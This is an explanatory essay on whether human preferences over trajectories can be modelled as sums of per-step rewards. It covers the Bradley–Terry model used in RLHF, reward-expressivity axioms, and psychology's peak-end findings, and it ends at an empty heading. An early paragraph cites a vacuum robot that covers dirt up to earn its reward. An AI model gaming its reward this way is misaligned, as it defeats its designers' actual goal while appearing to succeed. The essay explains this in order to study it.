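# Non-additive human preferences over trajectories and the partial-return assumption

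## What does it mean to treat a preference as a sum of rewards?

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from people who compare examples of behaviour. A person watches two short clips of a robot or a game-playing program and picks the better one. An algorithm infers a numerical reward from hundreds or thousands of these choices, then trains the system to earn as much of it as possible. To infer the reward, the algorithm needs a formula for how the person chose. Researchers usually assume that the person scores each moment of a clip, adds up the scores and tends to pick the clip with the larger total. They call that total the partial return and the assumption the partial-return assumption.

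People may not judge a clip by adding up the rewards of its individual moments. A clip can be good because of where it leads, because its end makes up for its beginning, or because of a pattern that no single moment shows. Computer scientists, psychologists and moral philosophers have all worked on versions of the question of whether preferences over behaviour are additive.

### Steps, trajectories and returns

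The assumption belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. For example, if the agent is a delivery robot on a grid of streets, its state is the square it occupies and its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. Its policy might be to take the shortest route to the destination.

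A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, which here runs from the depot to the doorstep. A segment is a stretch of a trajectory, such as a clip of a few seconds.

A per-step reward is a number for a single state and action. The delivery robot might get −1 for every move and 0 once it is at the destination. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The sum often gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the robot's first move subtracts 1 point from the return, its second 0.9 and its third 0.81.

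Designers often cannot write down the right reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A simple substitute can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera registers no dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up. Designers can instead ask people to compare attempts, since a person who could not define a good backflip can still recognise the better of two.

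### From a choice between clips to a reward

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes in parallel. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a neural network currently predicts. Software shows a person pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories, as clips one to two seconds long, and the person chooses between them. The network is trained to predict rewards that fit the choices collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

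What connects a choice to a reward is the preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. Take two three-step clips of the delivery robot. In clip A it makes two moves and then stands at the destination, for rewards of −1, −1 and 0. In clip B it is still on its way after three moves, for −1, −1 and −1. The partial returns, which leave out whatever came before the clip and whatever comes after, are −2 and −3. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns them into a probability:

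P(A preferred to B) = exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.73

Dividing top and bottom by exp(−2) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is the logistic function of the difference between the two partial returns, so the probability depends only on that difference. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

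In practice nobody knows the rewards, so the network infers them from people's choices. It starts with arbitrary rewards, which imply a probability for every recorded choice. The cross-entropy loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of that probability. With the rewards above, the loss is about 0.31 if the person picks clip A and about 1.31 if they pick clip B. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. A verdict of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that the person could not compare are left out.

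Because the model adds the rewards together, the loss from a single choice has the same slope with respect to the reward of every step in a clip. In the example, if the person picks A, that slope is −0.27 for each of A's three steps, regardless of which steps led to the choice. The network can learn to distinguish a good moment from those around it only by training on many clips in which similar moments appear alongside different ones. Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero.

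### Where the formula came from

The idea of adding up step scores is older than 2017. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, modelled an expert who compares two short runs from the same starting state. The expert has a target policy in mind and adds up how far each run strays, at each step, from what that policy would have done. The expert tends to prefer the run with the smaller total. The experts in the tests were programs that followed this model, not people.

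Other early methods did not use a sum over steps. Some scored a trajectory as a whole, for instance by the share of its states that fell in each region of the state space. Wirth and colleagues list these next to methods that split the score into a part for each state and action. The split gives every step its own reward, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it. But they note that it assumes the expert's judgment depends only on the current state and action, and they call the decomposition "error prone" where that assumption fails.

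Christiano and colleagues combined the sum with a deep neural network and made it work on Atari games and simulated robots. They first state, without noise, that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment to another whenever its rewards add up to more. The logistic formula then adds noise, so the person prefers the segment with the larger sum more often, but not always.

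Their success made the formula popular, but it is weak evidence about how people judge. In many runs, a program stood in for the person and chose whichever clip had the higher true reward, so the assumption held by construction. When real people compared the clips, the agent did better on some tasks than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback may provide a better-shaped reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only report noisy sums of the true reward.

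Five years later, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that nearly all recent work relied on partial return, including the work behind the best-known language models. For language models, though, the whole response usually counts as a single step, so the sum has only one term.

The formula is still standard. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which transfers preferences from old robot tasks to new ones, gives as background a reward for each state–action pair, the sum of these rewards over the segment, the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss. Apart from the handling of ties and random answers, this is the 2017 method. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) say in *SP3O* that most of the literature has assumed this formula, though their own method adds an estimate of what follows the segment. *Implicit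 Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return as one of two mainstream models. The other is regret, which scores a segment by how far its decisions fell short of the best available.

Tests also still build in this assumption. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reached an average success rate of 97% on six simulated manipulation tasks, using a scripted teacher that always preferred the segment with more reward. Such a result can show that an algorithm recovers a sum of rewards when the teacher's preferences are based on one, but not whether a human teacher's preferences would be.

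### The assumptions inside the formula

The formula packs several claims about people into one line, and any of them can fail while the rest hold.

**The reward depends only on the present step.** A reward of this kind is Markov; one that also depends on earlier states and actions is history-dependent. Suppose an assistant answers the same question twice in the same words. The second answer is worth less than the first, but a Markov reward must give both the same value unless the state records that the question has been answered. Whether a Markov reward is adequate therefore depends on what the state contains. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four observations instead of one, and they mention that a recurrent network could take in the whole sequence. Wirth and colleagues point out that the Markov property fails easily when the expert knows more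 about the situation than the policy's state description includes.

**The partial return weights every step equally**, so shuffling the rewards within a clip doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes a person is indifferent to when things happen, and that discounting would also be reasonable. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, puts a discounted return into the Bradley–Terry formula. With γ = 0.9, clips A and B score −1.9 and −2.71, and the probability of choosing A falls from 0.73 to 0.69. The methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed leave out the discount when they score a trajectory, on the grounds that an expert should not have to think about decay. A discounted return is still a sum, and someone who cares more about late steps than early ones likewise violates equal weighting but not additivity.

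**The partial-return model ignores everything outside the segment.** Knox and colleagues compare two clips from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step. In one, the agent makes only optimal moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes only bad moves. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that viewers are equally likely to prefer either clip, although most would presumably favour the agent moving towards the goal. A similar problem arises when clips start in different states. Wilson and colleagues avoided it by starting both runs from the same state. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments that way, and they acknowledge that different starting points make comparisons harder to interpret. A person may prefer a clip because the agent started in a good position, not because of what it did.

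**Errors follow a logistic curve.** *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains the curve with a model in which a person perceives the worth of each option plus a random error, and picks whichever comes out higher. If the two errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference has a logistic distribution, and the Bradley–Terry formula follows. Wilson and colleagues used normally distributed noise instead. With their noise level, a gap of 1 in worth gives a 0.84 probability of picking the better option, compared with 0.73 under Bradley–Terry, though part of that difference is only a matter of scale.

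Under both curves, the error rate approaches zero as the gap widens. Real raters occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random response. This lowers the predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 95%. The formula also makes the error rate depend only on the gap, so a one-point difference between two one-second clips is assumed to be exactly as easy to spot as a one-point difference between two hour-long recordings.

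Treating a preference as a sum of rewards also requires a more basic assumption, that each segment has a score. Dong and colleagues give an example of three responses in a cycle, where each is preferred to the next with probability two-thirds. If the choices came from scores, the log odds around the cycle would sum to zero. They sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, so no reward, additive or otherwise, can reproduce these choices. Such a cycle can appear when a data set pools the choices of people who disagree, even if each person is consistent.

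### When adding up is no restriction

The most important of these claims is the one about what a reward may depend on. Without it, the reward at each step could depend on everything that has happened so far, so any score of a trajectory could be written as a sum of rewards.

The proof takes two lines. Let U be any rule that gives a number to a trajectory and to each of its prefixes, that is, to the trajectory cut off after one step, after two steps, and so on. Define the reward of step t as the amount by which that step changes the score:

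r(t) = U(steps 1 to t) − U(steps 1 to t−1)

When we add up the rewards, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The sum is therefore the score of the whole trajectory minus the score of the empty trajectory, which is a constant we can set to zero.

A person might judge an outing entirely by its best moment. Three moments of quality 2, 5 and 3 then make an outing worth 5. The scores of the prefixes are 2, 5 and 5, and each reward is the increase in score, so the rewards are 2, 3 and 0. If the same moments come in the order 5, 2, 3, the rewards are 5, 0 and 0. The rewards add up to 5 in both orders, but the best moment's reward is 3 in the first and 5 in the second, because it depends on what came before it.

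If we now require that a moment of a given quality always earn the same reward, no choice of rewards can represent this person's preferences. The person is indifferent between an outing of 5 and 5 and an outing of 5 and 2, so the rewards for 5 and 2 would have to be equal. But the person prefers 5 and 5 to 2 and 2, which requires a higher reward for 5 than for 2. The same two comparisons also rule out a discounted sum of rewards.

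Dong, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the identity in *Turns Matter* to train an assistant that watches a video stream and decides at every turn whether to speak or wait. One overall score covers the whole interaction. To get a reward for each turn, they keep everything the assistant did up to and including that turn, rescore the interaction as if the assistant had stayed silent from then on, and subtract the corresponding score for the previous turn. These differences add up exactly to the overall score minus the score of an assistant that never speaks. The training then credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onward, so a redundant late reply no longer gets credit for an early success.

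Their overall score is not additive in any ordinary sense. One of its terms deducts twice the fraction of replies that repeat information already given. Suppose the assistant makes a new point, repeats it, and then makes another new point. The deduction is 0 after the first reply, 1 after the second, and 2/3 after the third. If each reply's reward is the resulting change in score, the repetition gets −1 and the third reply gets +1/3, only because it lowers the fraction of repeated replies. If the repetition had come last, it would have received −2/3 and the other replies 0. In both cases the rewards add up exactly to the term's final value, but a reply's reward no longer reflects that reply alone.

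Many rewards depend on more than the present step but less than the entire past, such as the four-frame reward for Atari or one given by a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the few past events that matter. The state itself can also include information about the past. If it includes the full record of everything so far, every history-dependent reward is Markov by definition. Evidence therefore can't refute the claim that a person's preferences are additive until we specify what the state includes.

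Treating a preference as a sum of rewards rules out certain patterns of choice once someone specifies what a state contains and requires the reward for each step to be fixed without regard to the other steps. For example, if two outings end with the same moment, replacing that moment with another in both outings must not change the preference between them. Someone who cares only about the best moment violates this rule, because they prefer 5 then 1 to 2 then 1 but are indifferent between 5 then 5 and 2 then 5.

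## Which preferences can be written as a sum of per-step rewards?

Suppose a robot paints the two shutters of a window, first the left and then the right, and can paint each one amber (a) or blue (b). The owner doesn't care about the colour as long as the shutters match, and so prefers the sequences aa and bb to ab and ba. The robot's state records which shutter it is working on, but not the colour it used on the left one.

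No per-step rewards fit this preference. Let u1(a) and u1(b) be the rewards for the two colours on the left shutter, and u2(a) and u2(b) the rewards on the right. They can differ between the two steps, so the argument covers discounting too. If each matching sequence had a higher total than each mixed one, the two matching sequences together would have a higher total than the two mixed ones together. But the combined totals are:

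aa and bb: u1(a) + u2(a) + u1(b) + u2(b)

ab and ba: u1(a) + u2(b) + u1(b) + u2(a)

Both lines contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. Amber is the better colour for the right shutter after amber, and blue is better after blue, but fixed rewards can only favour the same colour in both cases.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two sets of rewards that produce the same preference ordering express the same goal. The owner's wish is a meaning that Markov rewards can't express until the state includes more information.

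### A test for noisy choices

Real choices are noisy, so a single odd answer proves nothing. Under the logistic model, the log odds of choosing one sequence over another equal the difference between their totals. For aa against ab, the left shutter's reward cancels and leaves u2(a) − u2(b). For bb against ba, what remains is u2(b) − u2(a). Therefore:

log odds(aa over ab) + log odds(bb over ba) = 0

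Under an additive reward, if 80% of answers favour aa over ab, only 20% should favour bb over ba. If 80% favour the matching pair both times, each log odds is ln 4 and their sum is about 2.77 instead of zero. With 100 independent answers to each question, the standard error of the sum is about 0.35, so chance is an implausible explanation. Even 60% on both questions would put the sum nearly three standard errors above zero. An additive reward model fitted to the 80% answers could do no better than predict 50% for both questions. Its rewards would imply that colour is irrelevant, although the answers are quite predictable.

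The test doesn't depend much on the logistic curve. The two log odds sum to zero exactly when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the probabilities sum to 1 under any symmetric error curve that depends only on the gap between totals. They still do if some fraction of answers are random 50/50 guesses. The average probabilities across raters also sum to 1 if every rater adds up rewards, even if their rewards differ, as long as the same group answers both questions.

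Unlike the cycle test from Dong and colleagues, this test detects non-additive preferences even when scores for whole trajectories can represent them. The shutter owner's preferences pass the cycle test because a score of 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mixed one represents them.

### What independence forbids

Economists worked out the general condition long before reinforcement learning used it. They studied preferences over bundles with several components, such as a week's dinners. Independence means that if two bundles share some components, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared components are. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when at least three components matter, complete, transitive and continuous preferences that satisfy independence for every group of components can be represented by a sum with one score per component. Tjalling Koopmans studied the case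 where the components are periods of time. He added stationarity, which means that putting the same first period in front of two plans, and so postponing both, doesn't change which is better. Together with independence across periods, stationarity makes the scoring rule the same in every period, apart from discounting at a constant rate.

Independence rules out any case where one step changes the value of another. For example, a punchline is worth little without the set-up, and fish tonight is less appealing after fish last night. G. E. Moore described the same phenomenon in moral philosophy, using the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values.

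There are weaker and stronger versions of the condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start with memorylessness, which lets a person ignore the past when comparing two futures. With the standard axioms for gambles, it gives every step two numbers, a reward r and a positive multiplier m:

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(the rest)

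An accident might have a multiplier of 0.5, so that everything afterwards matters half as much. The past can then change how strongly someone prefers one future to another, but not which one they prefer. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum. Under additivity, the past can't change the strength of the preference either. The shutter owner's preferences violate even memorylessness, because the first colour reverses the ranking of the options for the second.

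### The reward hypothesis as five axioms

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions preferences must satisfy for this to be true. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Gambles are needed because a ranking of guaranteed outcomes shows only their order, while the chance of disaster a person would accept for a better outcome shows how much better they consider it.

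The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which of them the person prefers.
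- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms hold exactly when every whole history can be given a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. They don't restrict how the steps of a history combine. The independence axiom here concerns gambles. It is easier to defend than independence between steps, because only one outcome of a gamble happens, while all the steps of a trajectory happen and one can spoil or complete another.

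Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B, the person is indifferent between these gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

The axiom means that putting t in front of both futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). Suppose γ(t) is 1, t is a day on a scenic train, A is a week in the mountains and B is a week at home. The first coin toss gives either the train followed by the week in the mountains, or the week at home alone. The second gives either the train followed by the week at home, or the week in the mountains alone. Both tosses offer an even chance of the train, of the mountains and of home, so the axiom requires indifference between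 them. A person who enjoys the train only as the start of a mountain holiday will prefer the first toss.

Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the present step, such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and subsequent history h, and the person prefers whatever has the higher expected u. The discount is the γ from the time axiom, and the reward is unique apart from its scale. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formal version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

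Because the discount can vary from step to step, the theorem also covers preferences that are not additive. An early step with a low γ shrinks the contribution of every later step, so how much a step contributes depends on what came before it. The return is an ordinary undiscounted sum only if γ(t) = 1 for every step, and Bowling and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the additivity axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh.

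The preference for matching shutters satisfies the first four axioms, with a utility of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but it violates the axiom about time. That axiom requires the utility gap between aa and ab to be γ(a) times the gap between amber and blue on the right shutter alone. Since aa is better than ab, amber would have to be better than blue on the right shutter. But bb is better than ba, which would require blue to be better, so no choice of discounts can satisfy the axiom.

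### An algorithm that decides

The axioms apply to every possible history, but a designer more often has one environment and one task, and wants to know whether some Markov reward can express that task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, it shows that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

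In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should pick any direction and always move that way. Its state is its position, and no Markov reward gives the four acceptable policies a higher value than all the others. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so a policy that repeats one action is also optimal, although the task forbids it. The trajectory version of this example is the shutter problem with an owner who wants the colours to differ.

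Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. It treats the reward of each state–action pair as an unknown. The return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of these unknowns, where the weights count how often each pair occurs, with discounting. "This trajectory is better than that one" therefore becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm requires every such inequality to hold by at least a margin ε and uses linear programming to find the largest possible ε. If it is positive, the solution contains the rewards. For the shutters, two of the inequalities are:

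u2(a) − u2(b) ≥ ε

u2(b) − u2(a) ≥ ε

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin ε exists. For policies, the weights are the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. If the task specifies a set of acceptable policies, they only need to be compared with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the task's description, but that description can be very long if it ranks every policy, since ten states with four actions each allow about a million deterministic policies.

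They then drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples. But people's goals aren't random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often those goals would be inexpressible.

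The answer also depends on whether the reward must only make one policy optimal or must order all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, some Markov reward always makes it optimal. A reward of 1 for amber and 0 for blue satisfies the owner by making the robot paint both shutters amber. But the same reward ranks both mixed pairs above two blue shutters, so if there is only enough amber paint for one shutter, the robot will produce a mismatched pair. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to order all policies correctly, since training rarely finds the best one. The case for this is even stronger when the reward comes from human comparisons, because most of the clips people compare show imperfect behaviour.

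### Several goals, and risk

A preference can fail to have a Markov reward even if it is built entirely from Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent has several rewards and a rule for trading them off, a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ordering of policies only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes rules that maximise the smaller of two expected rewards and rules that give the first reward strict priority over the second. If a robot is supposed to serve two people equally well, whom it should help next may depend on whom it has helped so far.

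Goals with different time horizons cause a similar problem. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

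| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again and end up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that this problem is general. If each goal may have its own discount factor, no combined Markov preference can satisfy the axioms for gambles, stay consistent with earlier plans, and rank two options equally whenever they are equally good for every goal.

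The remedy is to shrink each goal's weight over time by its own discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person now sticks to the plan. With constant discount factors, the weights depend only on the date, so a plan's value is still a sum of daily rewards, each depending only on the date and that day's activity. The preference is therefore additive, even though it has no Markov reward unless the state includes the date.

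Risk aversion is a separate case. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this with a utility that flattens out as the return grows, such as its square root. Nine extra points are then worth 3 to someone who has none, but only 1 to someone who already has 16, so a step's worth depends on earlier steps. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce such a utility as its return, at least if the discount factor is 0.5 or more. In that case, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A utility that flattens out keeps the original order but isn't such a copy.

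The square root doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain, though. A risk-averse person may therefore rank recorded clips by their summed rewards, but not rank policies by their expected sums, because each policy is a gamble over trajectories. So even if a sum of rewards matches a person's ranking of clips, maximising its expected value may not lead to the policy they want.

Their theorem has an exception when each state can arise in only one way, because the state then determines the whole past and a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another environment.

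### Adding memory to the state

The standard defence of Markov rewards generalises this exception by adding the past to the state whenever a reward has to depend on it. Bowling and colleagues note that the telescoping identity from the previous section splits the utility given by the four axioms for gambles into per-step rewards. If the state includes the full history, any preference that breaks only the axiom about time can therefore be written as a sum of per-step rewards.

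Sometimes the repair requires only a small addition to the state. The shutters example needs one extra bit to record the colour of the left shutter, and a small automaton can often track more complicated patterns. Pitis's approach needs one extra number per goal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a single quantity, called a stock, that tracks the reward so far. Abel and Ho mention that this accommodates goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

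Recording the full history, however, can make the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length, as Pitis calculates. If the robot has to paint 30 shutters, there are more than a billion possible colour sequences. When each sequence is a separate state with its own reward, learning the reward for one doesn't help to predict the reward for another. If the shutters only have to match, the state could record just the first colour and whether any later shutter differed from it, but someone has to know that in advance. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with axioms for preferences that may depend on the full history. It computes utility step by step, with rules that may also depend on the history, and only then reduces the history to a smaller state.

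Describing behavior in more detail can also make the reward harder to fit. Dong and colleagues studied reward models that score whole responses rather than steps and learn from the pooled choices of many people. A finer description lets the model distinguish more responses, but it also exposes more preference cycles that no score can fit. On synthetic data and three real data sets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same problem could well arise when designers add history to the state if raters disagree about which parts of the past matter.

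Memory has a different drawback for Pitis's procrastinator. The person follows the original plan because the first day's weights determine all later choices, so they remain bound by what they wanted that day even if their preferences change. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade gradually, which gives up a little consistency.

### Where memory doesn't help

The axioms for gambles are more restrictive. Suppose a factory wants to maximise output while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit. Plan A meets the limit, and plan B is faster but exceeds it, so the factory prefers A. Now suppose it must choose between two coin flips, one between A and a very safe plan C, and the other between B and C. If both gambles meet the limit, the factory prefers the one with B because it produces more. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an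 example with the same structure and show that such constraints can also violate continuity. Remembering the past does not help, because the limit applies to the average over possible histories, not to each one.

Continuity also fails for anyone who puts safety strictly first. If every gamble with any chance of a catastrophe is worse than every safe one, no gamble between a good outcome and the catastrophe can be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom and derives rewards that are lists of numbers. The agent compares two returns by their first entries and uses later entries only to break ties. If the first entry measures safety, the agent takes the safer route whatever the other entries are. The theorem still assumes memorylessness, so it excludes the matching shutters example.

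Two papers from 2026 change other parts of the framework. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* replaces the reward with a preference margin, a number for each pair of state–action pairs. The margins needn't be differences between rewards, so they can represent cyclic preferences, but they still don't depend on the past. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* considers agents that deliberately randomise their actions. It applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, and still derives a reward and a discount for each state and action.

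Philosophers dispute the completeness axiom most. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that some values, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Other things may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. For example, there may be no number of breakfasts that a walk on the beach is worth. They argue that writing down a reward function rules out both possibilities.

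Incomparability is the more serious of the two objections for systems that learn from comparisons. A person can lack a common unit and still make consistent choices, and if those choices satisfy the axioms, the theorem supplies the unit. But incomparability affects the choices themselves. A small improvement to one of two equally good clips should make it the favourite, whereas if the clips are incomparable, the person may be unable to choose even after the improvement. The method of Christiano and colleagues leaves incomparable pairs out, so its data make people's preferences look more complete than they are.

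People also violate the independence axiom for gambles. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the 89% chance of $1 million is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, many of them switch to the gamble for $5 million. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This answer may be good enough for a designer who can state a goal carefully, but it is less helpful for an algorithm that can learn only from people's choices.

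Pitis also questions axioms that start from trajectories, because people often judge what happened by considering what could have happened instead. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets no one, the rest of the trip may be exactly like a safe one, but most passengers would still object. Skalse and Abate discuss a related kind of task, such as "always be able to return to the start", which depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. In any one known environment, some Markov reward orders policies correctly for such a task, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the dependence on possibilities makes no real difference. A designer can penalise overtaking on a particular bend, but only after working out that another car could have been there.

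## How do people judge experiences that unfold over time?

A sum of rewards can represent preferences only if they satisfy the axioms in the previous section. Whether people's preferences satisfy them can be shown only by experiments. Psychologists have mostly studied pain and pleasure, because people can report how they feel from moment to moment, and researchers can then compare these reports with each person's judgment of the whole experience.

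### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant, but less so. The students expected a third trial, and when given the choice of which earlier trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

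If people chose the trial with less total discomfort, nobody would have chosen the long one, because it contained all the discomfort of the short one plus another half minute of it. The students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the averages were almost identical, at 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. During the extra half minute the average fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so continuously rating discomfort can't explain the result.

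A sum of rewards could still fit these choices if mild discomfort had a positive reward. But Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the warming water after 60 seconds if they could have a dry towel instead. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the last half minute was bad in itself and still made the whole trial seem better.

Most of the students kept track of time. Six thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine noticed no difference, but on average the group judged the durations correctly. They made little use of this knowledge in choosing. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with their judgments of which trial caused more discomfort overall, but at only 0.16 with their judgments of which lasted longer.

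### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In its simplest form, for an unpleasant experience:

remembered discomfort = (worst moment + last moment) / 2

A more general version gives the two moments different weights, w and 1 − w.

Varey and Kahneman tested the rule in 1992 on judgments of other people's experiences. They showed participants discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an ordeal such as loud drilling. Two of these series illustrate how the rule differs from a sum:

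| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The second episode is worse by the sum but better by the peak-end rule, and participants judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the series, the peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in judgments, and duration explained only another 3%. The second episode is also better by the average, so this pair alone can't show whether people follow the average or the peak-end rule.

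No fixed per-step rewards can reproduce the peak-end rule, even if they vary by time step. Adding a fourth rating of 4 to the series 2, 5, 8 lowers the score from 8 to 6, but adding it to 2, 2, 2 raises the score from 2 to 4. A fixed reward for that fourth moment would shift both totals in the same direction. However, if the state records just two values, the worst rating so far and the latest one, the telescoping identity turns the rule into a sum of per-step rewards.

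### Duration neglect

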